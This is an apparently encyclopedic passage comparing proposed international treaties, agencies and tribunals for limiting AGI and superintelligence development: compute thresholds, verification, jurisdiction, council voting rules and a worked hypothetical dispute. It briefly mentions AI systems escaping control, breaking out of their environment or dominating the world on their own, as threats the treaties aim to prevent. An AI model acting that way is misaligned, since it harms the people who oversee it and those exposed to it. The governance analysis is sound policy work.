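# Proposals for an international tribunal to oversee and limit the development of artificial general intelligence

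## What an AGI tribunal would be and what it would decide

An AGI tribunal would be an international body with the power to rule that an artificial intelligence project breaches a limit agreed by states, and to order the project to slow down or stop. No such tribunal exists, and the people who have proposed something like it write about treaties, agencies, councils and courts instead. Their designs differ considerably, including on whether the accused would get a hearing.

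"Tribunal" here means a body that hears a dispute, applies a rule to the facts and issues a decision that binds the parties. Its members need not be judges. A council of government delegates can do the same job if it hears both sides and applies a written rule, though the delegates will have interests in the outcome that a judge should not have. A treaty agency is a permanent international body that sets standards, grants licences or inspects under a treaty, and it may or may not include a tribunal.

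### The limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) defines an AGI by breadth, as a system not confined to any one domain of tasks. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) defines it by level of ability, as AI at or above the human standard. A system that can attempt nearly any task but does half of them badly might meet the first definition and not the second, so a treaty would have to fix one definition for a tribunal to apply.

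Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. It could arise through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human ability. Frontier AI is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change with every major release.

A judge would find all of these words hard to apply. To decide whether a laboratory was building an AGI, a tribunal would need expert evidence on a contested concept and on how it applied to a model that might be half finished. Drafters therefore tend to choose something that can be counted, such as FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used to train a model measures the size of the training run. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule or ban applies.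 The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

For a large language model, a common rule of thumb puts the total at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes out at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Someone who cannot see inside the company can get a similar figure from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of that speed, perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days.

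The threshold appeals to treaty drafters largely because an inspector can estimate training compute from the hardware, without access to the model. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, points out that states can count, track and withhold chips, and that very few firms supply them. However, FLOP measure the size of a training run, not what the model can do. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year. Baker expects that the parties might have to revise it periodically.

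Baker also distinguishes three things a binding rule could cover: particular uses of AI, the development of AI systems, and the supply of chips. This choice largely determines when disputes would reach a tribunal. A dispute about a forbidden use usually arises after the model is released, while a dispute about development can arise during a training run, when an order to stop could still keep the system from being completed. One development rule Baker considers would require approval from the other parties, or from a treaty body, before anyone trains an advanced system. The breach would then be training without permission, which is probably easier to prove than the exact size of a run.

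### Ruling as a separate job

A regime that limits AI development must assign four tasks: making the rules, checking compliance, ruling on alleged breaches, and enforcing the rulings. A tribunal does the third task, as a traffic court does for speeding, where a legislature sets the limit, the police measure speeds, and the state collects the fine.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Inspectors do this work and produce evidence. For example, they might report that 10,000 chips ran at full capacity for a month. Whether that breached the treaty would depend on whether the chips performed one training run or three, whether an exemption applied, and which state was responsible for the company. Someone would have to decide these points, because the inspectors' measurements would not settle them.

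The nuclear regime divides the tasks among different bodies, none of which is a court. Chesterman (2021) uses it as his model for AI in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the rule, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, meets five times a year and evaluates compliance. The agency has no enforcement powers of its own and has relied, in extreme cases, on the UN Security Council. Government representatives therefore vote on whether a state has breached the rule, and a state that wants to contest their ruling has to argue with other states.

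There are practical reasons to separate ruling from inspection and enforcement. An inspector who also judges has to assess their own work, and a body that must enforce its own rulings has a reason to avoid finding against a powerful state. But separating these tasks takes more time, and a training run can be over in a few months.

### How an international court gets a case

Unlike domestic courts, international courts mostly depend on the consent of the states involved for their jurisdiction, the legal power to decide a given dispute between given parties. A state can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes there, or by making a general declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance. For an AI treaty, the dispute clause is the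 natural choice because a state accused of secretly training a forbidden model is unlikely to agree to a trial afterwards.

The rules a tribunal could apply also depend on consent. Chesterman explains that international law generally does not prohibit a state from doing something unless the state has accepted the prohibition, either by treaty or through general practice that states treat as law. Such practice already obliges states to ensure that activities under their control do not harm other states. For most activities, this duty requires only due diligence, meaning a reasonable effort given the science and the state's means. A state that has made this effort is not responsible for an accident or a rogue group's malicious act, but it must notify the states at risk. Chesterman concludes that if a general AI were capable of seizing military assets, a state would have the same two duties,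 to try to prevent the harm and to give notice if it happens. Neither duty limits training runs, so without a treaty a tribunal would have very little law to apply.

Standing, the right to bring a case, is an awkward requirement for AI limits because the complaining state has usually not yet suffered any harm. Courts have sometimes interpreted standing broadly. The ICJ let The Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention although the alleged victims were not Gambians. A careful drafter would not rely on courts to do this and would write into the treaty that any party may bring a case.

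Only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ, but private firms build most frontier models. A private company's acts do not automatically count as acts of its home state, though the state can be held responsible for failing to prevent them if a treaty or custom obliged it to do so. According to Baker, a treaty could require each state to pass domestic laws that bind its companies or, less commonly, place duties on the companies directly. He thinks states would still be mainly responsible for enforcing the regime and remedying breaches, even if companies had direct duties.

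A court can order provisional measures, which bind the parties while the case is still open. The ICJ grants them when it appears to have jurisdiction, the applicant's claimed right is plausible, and irreparable damage could occur before the judgment. A remedy is what the final judgment requires, such as stopping the unlawful conduct, undoing its effects or paying for the damage. In AI cases, provisional measures may well matter more than remedies. Chesterman complains that appeals in national courts can take years, by which time the technology in the case is obsolete. A finished model is also a computer file, and Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy warned that an AGI would be much easier to reproduce than earlier disruptive technologies. If a court ordered the model deleted two years on, someone could already have copied it.

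### A test case

A hypothetical dispute makes the designs easier to compare. State A complains that a company based in State B is training a model above the agreed limit, in a data centre in State C. State B denies it. All three states have joined the treaty. Anyone designing a tribunal has to answer five questions about this dispute.

1. **Who may sue?** State A has suffered no damage, only a risk that every other state shares. A treaty could also let an agency or a prosecutor bring the case, which would spare A the diplomatic cost of accusing B.

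2. **Whom?** The company is doing the training, B has authority over the company, and C has authority over the building. If C had stayed out of the treaty, its absence could sink the case against B as well. In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954 the ICJ refused to decide a claim because it would first have had to rule on the conduct of Albania, which had not consented.

3. **On what proof?** A may have satellite pictures, records of chip sales and some intelligence that it would rather not show to anyone. The company holds the training logs, and C controls the door. Somebody must have the power to go in and look, or else the tribunal needs a rule about what it may infer when B or C refuses.

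4. **What can the tribunal order meanwhile?** If the run has six weeks left and the hearing takes a year, a tribunal without provisional measures is deciding about history. If it can halt the run on a plausible complaint, A has a cheap way to delay a rival's company, and B will want compensation for a false alarm.

5. **Who enforces the decision?** C could cut the power to the data centre and B could punish the company, but they are the states most likely to be on the losing side. A state that wins at the ICJ and sees the judgment ignored may turn to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

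The question of proof is the one on which a compute threshold helps most. It does nothing for enforcement.

### Proposals from 2018 to 2022

Calls for an AGI treaty came before any detailed proposal for who would rule on a breach. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a Benevolent AGI Treaty, to be ratified by all members of the United Nations, to prevent an arms race between states, companies and what they called rogue actors. The treaty would be based on the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 that came out of a 2017 conference on AI. They preferred to have a special UN agency build the world's first and only AGI as a joint project, much as several countries built the International Space Station together.

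For a world not ready for that, they proposed a global watchdog agency to track state and corporate AGI programmes. The treaty would be its charter, and it would have jurisdiction in every country, but only over AGI development. It would have legal authority to intercept unlawful attempts to develop AGI and to "unilaterally terminate or freeze such programs".

In the test case, the agency would investigate without A having to sue and, if it found a breach, would freeze the run. But the design gives inspection, ruling and enforcement to one organisation and includes no separate body to hear disputes, so B could contest the accusation only before the agency that made it. It is also unclear how the agency would freeze a data centre if the host government objected. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy acknowledged that such a body was less likely to be created than the joint project, since it is perhaps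 easier to bring people together to do something than to set up a group that tells everyone else what not to do.

Chesterman's proposal came three years later and involves more modest powers. His hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency would copy the IAEA's bargain, in which states get access to beneficial technology in return for renouncing its dangerous uses. It would develop safety standards, gather and share information on AI systems that nobody admits to owning, and act as the contact point in emergencies. It would also enforce a few red lines, the main one being a ban on weaponising AI. Chesterman interprets this broadly enough to cover developing systems that pose "a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable". Another would require every deployed AI system to be traceable to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer, which would help A identify whom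 to accuse.

The only courts in Chesterman's scheme are national ones, alongside a national AI ombudsperson who could investigate and make recommendations. If the agency kept the IAEA's structure, A's complaint would go to a board of member states and, in a grave case, on to the Security Council. The board would probably have no limit to apply, because Chesterman thought the most realistic option for general AI was for states to agree on the principle of human control and periodically review whether research needed further restriction. It would also be far harder to establish that a model poses a real risk of escaping control than that a training run exceeded some number of FLOP, and B could contest a finding of risk with its own experts.

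Carayannis and Draper feared that a state might use an ASI to dominate the world by force, or that the ASI might do so on its own. Their Universal Global Peace Treaty would commit its members not to declare or wage war on one another, including AI-assisted war, and would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it. A companion Cyberweapons and AI Convention of 15 articles would forbid states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring AGI or ASI weapons.

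Complaints about breaches of the peace treaty would go to the United Nations, which Carayannis and Draper say could enforce it under Article 2 of the UN Charter. Article 2 is a weak basis for enforcement because it lists members' duties, such as settling disputes peacefully and refraining from force. The powers to impose sanctions and take military action are in Chapter VII and belong to the Security Council. An earlier draft, *Optimising society to constrain risk of war*, was more explicit. It proposed enforcing its bans on waging war first with sanctions and then with UN-approved armed action, which it equated with the status quo. The published version mentions arbitration by a peace commission, but for internal armed conflicts. The test case would probably fall outside both treaties anyway, because a company training a large commercial model is neither waging war nor, on the face of it,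 making a weapon.

None of the three proposals contains a tribunal for disputes about AI development. Baker surveyed the wider field in 2024 and found that calls for binding international rules on AI had remained abstract, without detailed proposals for what a regime would control or how it would work. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, which deals with biological threats, does recommend an AI treaty with clear jurisdictional boundaries, mutual recognition of enforcement actions and "dispute-resolution mechanisms".

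## A treaty agency with or without its own court

Proposals published since 2023 describe their institutions in more detail than earlier ones. Several would let an agency, or a network of agencies, decide whether an AI project may continue. A company or state that disagreed would apparently have to take its objection to the same officials. One proposal, from a Canadian think tank, adds a separate adjudicator.

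### The CIGI convention

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a framework convention on AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). In a framework convention, states first agree on broad aims and procedures, then negotiate specific duties in separate agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 works this way, and the Kyoto Protocol added emission targets five years later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose the format largely for speed, since states could adopt an urgent protocol without first settling the contentious ones. The climate precedent is not very encouraging on this point, because Kyoto took effect only in 2005.

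A Protocol on AI Safety would set the limits on AI development. A core group of states could adopt it first, but it would eventually have to cover every country. Each state would promise not to allow, within its "sphere of effective control", any AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. In the test case, this wording would probably cover both State B, the company's home, and State C, where the data centre is.

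The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their assessed risk to global public safety:

| Tier | Assessed risk | Who may develop the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Two | Manageable | Anyone with a licence that meets common global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

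The labels are a little confusing, since a "tolerable" system is more dangerous than a "manageable" one. The boundary between tiers two and three is the important one for a company, because no private firm may train a system above it, however careful the firm is.

A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the boundaries between tiers and whether to impose sanctions. A scientific commission would assess which tier a system belongs in, using capability tests and proxies such as training compute. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that issue licences and audit developers, and monitor states and firms. Only the joint laboratory could train systems above the limit for licensed development, and only with the council's authorisation.

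Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear power as a guide to how much risk society might tolerate. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below one in 10,000 per year. Such a limit would be difficult to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable records for loss of control over an AI system. Small risks also add up. If 20 systems each carried a risk of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 2%.

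When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators collect a reasonable range of risk estimates and act on the most conservative ones. Suppose the estimates for a model run from one in a million to one in a hundred. The company's permission to train it could then depend on whether the one-in-a-hundred estimate counts as reasonable. A judge could not produce a better estimate, but judges regularly decide whether an expert used a defensible method, so an adjudicator could usefully hear this dispute.

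### How much of the adjudicator is missing

The proposal describes the adjudicator in a few lines. The adjudicator would decide disputes between states that had joined the protocol, applying existing international law and any new legal frameworks the council adopted. It would also hear cases from countries whose own law was inadequate, for instance because they had no rules on who pays for harm caused by AI. This second role is unusual for an international court and suggests that companies or victims might appear before the adjudicator, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify who could bring such a case.

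After hearing a dispute and applying the rule, the adjudicator would send its findings to the council and recommend action, such as remedies or penalties. The council would decide on enforcement. It is unclear whether the adjudicator's decision would bind anyone. If it would not, the adjudicator would be closer to an advisory panel than to a tribunal.

Much would depend on the council's voting rule, which the CIGI proposal does not specify. World trade law used to have a similar arrangement, in which a panel of experts reported on a dispute and the member states decided whether to adopt the report. Until 1995 adoption required consensus, so the losing state could block it. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, and its members now adopt a report unless they all agree to reject it. If the council required consensus to adopt a ruling, B could lose before the adjudicator and then veto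 the result.

The proposal also leaves out:

- how many members the adjudicator would have, who would appoint them and for how long;
- whether a state that joined the protocol would automatically accept the adjudicator's jurisdiction;
- whether the adjudicator could order provisional measures, and how quickly it would have to rule;
- whether it could overturn the commission's choice of tier or the agency's refusal of a licence.

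The last item probably matters most to developers, whose most likely complaint is that the commission has put a model in the wrong tier. The listed functions do not clearly include hearing that complaint. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary and say existing institutions could fill some of the roles, so they may have left these gaps deliberately. Still, a drafter who wanted a working court would have to write most of its statute from scratch.

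### Agencies that could stop work themselves

The main proposal for an agency without its own court is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds this one. The treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

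The word "conditional" refers to the pause. Crossing the threshold would bring the developer under supervision without in itself breaching the treaty, and whether the work had to stop would depend on what the auditors found. The institutes would act much like a medicines regulator, which can refuse a drug even if its manufacturer has obeyed every rule. This makes the exact level of the threshold less important, since a harmless model above it could still go ahead. But someone has to decide what counts as unacceptable, and a company that disagrees with the decision cannot refute it by showing that it stayed below a set number. A summary of the treaty, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, cites the American nuclear regulator's goal for core damage, the same one in 10,000 per year.

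An earlier design, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. The decision would be almost mechanical, because a run over the cap would be a breach even if every auditor thought the model safe. The parties would negotiate an enforcement agency after agreeing on the cap, so at first no one could rule on breaches. The treaty did include protections for whistleblowers, which would help prove a breach. An engineer at the company in the test case would be a more reliable source on the size of the run than a satellite.

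*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most concentrated design. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. If MAGIC also policed the moratorium, it would be judging its own potential competitors. The CIGI convention gives its joint laboratory a similar monopoly over tier three but keeps the laboratory separate from the agency and the adjudicator.

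A monopoly creates a further problem that neither proposal adequately addresses. Once one laboratory does all the most dangerous work, the most serious possible breach is one by the laboratory itself. If a member state believed that the scientists there were about to train something they could not control, the CIGI design would let it object in the council, and perhaps before the adjudicator if the dispute could be framed as one between states. In MAGIC it would have to persuade the consortium.

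*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024 with Andrea Miotti as lead author, would divide power among several bodies and phase in its measures over several years. In the first phase, countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years. These measures include licences for training runs, computing facilities and applications, and bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment. National regulators could shut down a training run or revoke a licence. The second phase would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing the controls. The third phase would be scientific work on powerful AI that remains under human control.

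The international part of the plan has an executive board modelled on the UN Security Council. At a webinar on the plan, an audience member quoted its provision for permanent members with vetoes and asked whether the vetoes would make wide compliance impossible. David Wood, who chaired the webinar, posted the exchange on his blog, dw2, in November 2024 under the title *The Narrow Path – questions and answers*. The questioner compared the plan with events in 1946, when states failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. The American proposal that year, the Baruch Plan, would have removed the veto over punishments for violators, and the Soviet Union refused to accept this.

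Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that states could agree on a treaty much faster if they kept their vetoes. He suggested an initial treaty with vetoes to secure the emergency controls, and later a stronger one modelled on the Baruch Plan. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of speed, but if B or C were a permanent member under the first treaty, it could block any decision against itself. The states with permanent seats would probably be the ones with the most advanced AI companies.

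Discussion at the United Nations was at a much earlier stage. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former presidents, convened an expert panel on AGI under Jerome Glenn, the founder of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation. The panel included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Wood reported in May 2025, in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, that the panel made four recommendations to the General Assembly: an observatory to track progress towards AGI, an international certification system, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The proposed convention is similar in outline to CIGI's, with risk tiers, licensing, joint research facilities for riskier systems and red lines on development. The panel did not recommend a court. It thought an agency might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency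 but warned that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

The aims of these proposals have also changed over time. In 2023 Miotti proposed both a worldwide compute cap and, with Hausenloy and Dennis, a single institution that would build advanced AI on everyone's behalf. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) argued for a ban on superintelligence itself, which is closer to the halt that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such a ban again raises the problem of defining superintelligence, so it would need either a proxy such as compute or a body that could decide when a project was heading for superintelligence.

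### The test case under each design

Suppose again that the run has six weeks left when State A complains. The CIGI convention and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would handle the complaint quite differently.

Under the CIGI convention, A could bring a dispute against B and C because all three have joined. A would probably go to the agency first, since the agency monitors firms and the states must cooperate fully with verification. Inspectors would enter the data centre and estimate the size of the run. The commission would then have to decide which tier a half-trained model belongs in, and it would presumably rely on compute because there would be no finished system to test. If the run exceeded the maximum for licensed development, the company would be in breach, because only the joint laboratory could lawfully carry out a run that large.

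Nobody in this design can clearly stop the run at that point. The agency may recommend enforcement to the member states, and the adjudicator may recommend it to the council. The council could act immediately if its members met and agreed. Otherwise, the decision to cut the power would be up to C, which may be earning a good deal of money from the data centre. Unless the council acted within six weeks, the model would be finished before the adjudicator ruled.

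Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, A could pass its evidence to the network of institutes instead of suing, and the institutes would ask to audit the company. A company that had declared its run and passed its audits could continue, even above the threshold. If it had hidden the run, the institutes could demand an audit and, if they found the risk unacceptable, order a pause, perhaps within days. C would still have to carry out the order. The treaty would have to let the institutes order a pause solely because the company refused them entry, or the company could gain six weeks by refusing.

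This is faster, but it gives B little protection against a mistake. Suppose developers must declare any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspectors count 10,000 chips, assume as in the earlier example that they ran at 40% of full speed for 30 days, and arrive at slightly more than 10²⁵. If the chips ran at only 25% because the engineers had trouble connecting them, the true figure is about 6.5 × 10²⁴ and the company had nothing to declare. The training logs would show this. But if the institutes distrusted the logs, B would need someone else to examine them, and the treaty names nobody to do so.

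Mistakes can also favour the company. It might train several models that each stay below the limit and then merge them into a more capable one. Engineers cannot determine by measurement whether this counts as one training run or several, because the answer depends on how one reads the treaty.

### What a separate court adds

A court could correct both kinds of error, and its incentives would differ from the agency's. An agency official who lets a dangerous run continue may be blamed for a catastrophe, while one who pauses a harmless run mostly costs other people money, so officials will probably pause too often. This may well be the right bias for a technology that could kill a great many people, but it gives companies good reason to want a second opinion from someone who would not be blamed in the same way.

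The other concern is independence from the accuser. AI safety institutes belong to national governments. If A's own institute were part of the network, A would be helping to decide its own complaint, and B would object. A national body might also be too lenient with a company that its government wants to succeed. CIGI's accredited licensing bodies and the regulators in *A Narrow Path* would both carry this risk, especially in countries such as China, where regulators answer to the ruling party. An international court could hear a complaint that a national regulator had ignored a breach. An agency could do the same if its staff were international and states could not easily instruct them, so part of the benefit comes from taking the decision away from national bodies, which does not strictly require judges.

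Deep-sea mining regulation already combines an agency with a court. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its council can issue emergency orders that suspend operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. A separate Seabed Disputes Chamber of 11 judges from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes between states and the Authority. Companies with mining contracts can also bring certain cases to the chamber, which they could not do at the International Court of Justice.

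Under the convention, these judges can decide whether the Authority broke the rules, exceeded its powers or misused them, but they may not substitute their own discretion for the Authority's. A similar limit would suit AI. The judges could review whether the institutes had measured the run correctly, let the company reply and applied the same standard to everyone. They would leave it to the institutes, or to a political council, to decide whether a risk of one in 10,000 was too high. The analogy is weak on timing. A contract to explore the seabed lasts 15 years, so a dispute that takes a year or two is a nuisance for the parties, whereas a training run would end long before such a dispute was settled.

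### What a separate court costs

The obvious drawback of a court is delay, which European Union law addresses fairly well. A company that challenges a decision of the European Commission must normally obey it while the case continues, although the court can suspend the decision if the company shows sufficient reason. An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that a pause ordered by the agency would take effect at once and the court would then review it, ideally within weeks.

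The company would then bear the cost of the agency's mistakes. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for 30 days costs $14.4 million, which a treaty fund could repay. The delay could cost the company far more if its lead over its rivals was only a few months, and this loss would be hard to calculate. Even so, money can make up for most of the harm from a wrongful pause, while a wrongful decision to let the run finish may be impossible to undo. The treaty should therefore not let judges lift a pause early merely because the company has an arguable case. They should probably do so only when the agency's error is plain, such as when verified logs show that the run was below the limit.

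A reader of ControlAI's announcement of *A Narrow Path* suggested something similar. As the reader understood the plan, the computing provider or the developer would operate the kill switch, and might be slow to use it because a shutdown is expensive. The reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. Damages would discourage false alarms, including any encouraged by a rival state, but they could also make the regulator too cautious, particularly if the money came out of its own budget.

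Secrecy is a harder problem. To check the agency's work, judges would need to see training logs, details of the data centre and perhaps A's intelligence about the company. B would worry about its company's trade secrets, and A about its sources. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and some of the material could help another laboratory build the model that the treaty forbids. A small chamber of judges with security clearance could reduce the risk, but the parties would have to accept rulings whose reasons they could not read in full.

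The authorities could also contradict one another. In the CIGI design, the agency could accredit a national body that licenses a model under tier two, the commission could later move the model to tier three, the adjudicator could rule the licence still valid, and the council could impose sanctions anyway. The International Court of Justice faced a comparable conflict in 1992, when the United States and the United Kingdom were pressing Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya asked the court for provisional measures against the two countries. Three days after the hearings ended, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with their demands. The court then refused the measures because, under the UN Charter, obligations created by the Security Council's decision take priority over those in other treaties.

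The Charter contained a rule about which obligation came first. An AI treaty with both a council and a court would need one too, and it would have to cover the weeks before judgment, when the council might want the run stopped before the court had decided whether anyone had broken the treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not propose one. Their adjudicator only makes recommendations, so the council would presumably prevail, and B's best defence would be to win votes there.

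## Rulings by a council of states: the MIRI draft agreement

In the CIGI convention, an adjudicator would hear a dispute and a political council would decide how to respond. A draft agreement from November 2025 would give both jobs to a council of states. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The draft's 15 articles contain enough numbers and deadlines to work out fairly precisely what would happen to an accused project.

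The agreement would ban building ASI until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Each state would promise not to develop ASI and not to allow work within its jurisdiction that materially advances its development. Possible conditions for lifting the ban include a years-long record of success in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They offer the text as a goal and describe stages for reaching it, beginning with a joint declaration by the United States and China.

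### The limits and the monitoring

The draft defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so the draft presumes that any AI development exceeding the training limits without authorisation is an attempt to build ASI. In the test case, State A would have to prove only how large the run was and that nobody had approved it. Even if the company were training a translation model, the text gives it no clear way to rebut the presumption.

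The limits on training are:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** banned.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists:** banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** allowed if the state reports the run in advance, including its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** allowed without a report.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed this limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system, and because, by one historical estimate, the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.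 At that rate, if the first dangerous system needed a hundred times the limit today, the amount needed would fall to the limit in about four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and AI chips.

Monitoring depends on finding the hardware, so the draft would give each state 120 days to register its covered clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor the chips continuously, and officials would track new chips from the factory.

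If the monitors cannot establish that a cluster is doing only permitted work, the operator must switch it off. This rule would prevent a company from gaining six weeks by refusing entry to inspectors, which remains possible under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

Two bodies would run the system. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, would coordinate the monitoring. It could pause an approved training run that showed worrying capabilities, and in urgent cases the Director-General could tighten the FLOP limits immediately for 30 days. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit above the Technical Body. The Council's "proactive" decisions would require both members to agree, and either could veto a decision of the Technical Body.

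*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has articles on disputes and force nearly identical to those in the MIRI draft agreement, but a different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of its 15 seats, and countries elected from each region would hold the other ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, so no state would have a veto. The text includes a warning that its writers are not well-versed in international law.

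### From complaint to ruling

Article XI of the MIRI draft sets out how one state can accuse another. In the test case, A could complain about both B and C, because each must prevent forbidden training by anyone within its jurisdiction. The procedure would be:

1. A notifies B and C of its concern and sends copies to the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. B and C acknowledge the notice within 36 hours.
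3. They provide clarification within five days.
4. If this does not satisfy A, it may ask the council to help adjudicate. The council may have the Technical Body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. The council determines whether there was a violation.
6. If so, it may require more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other states use force or sabotage.

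The first two measures in the last step would apparently bind the accused, which makes the council closer to a tribunal than CIGI's adjudicator is. "Restrictions on AI activities" is broad enough to include an order to stop a run. But the council has no deadline for its finding and does not have to hold a hearing, show the accused the evidence or publish reasons. B's main chance to defend itself is the clarification it sends in the first five days.

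The voting rule matters most. The United States and China can rule against any state outside the council whenever the two agree. Either of them can also block a finding against itself, because the draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision. It could even block the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, that might produce the proof.

The version of the draft agreement on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let eight of the council's 15 members approve an inspection even if a permanent member objected. However, neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a council that can outvote it on national security.

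Scher and colleagues mention referral to the International Court of Justice only in a note about precedent, and Article XI does not provide for it. Their model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, allows two states to take a dispute to the court by mutual consent. A similar clause in the draft agreement would let state B refuse referral.

### What the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention

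The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its Article IX gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and the MIRI draft shortens this to five. Article XIV lets the convention's Executive Council help settle disputes by whatever means it thinks appropriate. Article XII provides for sanctions and, in grave cases, for taking the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

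Scher and colleagues say the convention's council has the power to recommend sanctions, but Article XII gives that power to the conference of all the parties. This matters because the MIRI draft has no body in which all member states vote, and a state that thought the two council members had treated it unfairly would have nowhere to take its complaint.

The larger change in the MIRI draft is that an inspection requires the approval of every council member, and the accused may be one of them. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council (31 of its 41 members) votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

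The convention's rule is strong as written, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared making an accusation that an inspection would fail to support, or provoking a retaliatory request to inspect their own sites. The MIRI draft would limit retaliation by allowing at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. It would do little to reduce the embarrassment of accusing a powerful state and finding nothing.

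### How long a forbidden run takes

Whether five days is fast enough depends on the size of the cluster. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier examples, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones, so the time needed to reach the ban is

seconds to 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

With 1,000 chips, this takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Scher and colleagues give times less than half as long because they assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, at 50% utilisation. Each chip then performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

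| Chips | Time at 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip | Time at the rate Scher and colleagues use | Their view of how hard the cluster is to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
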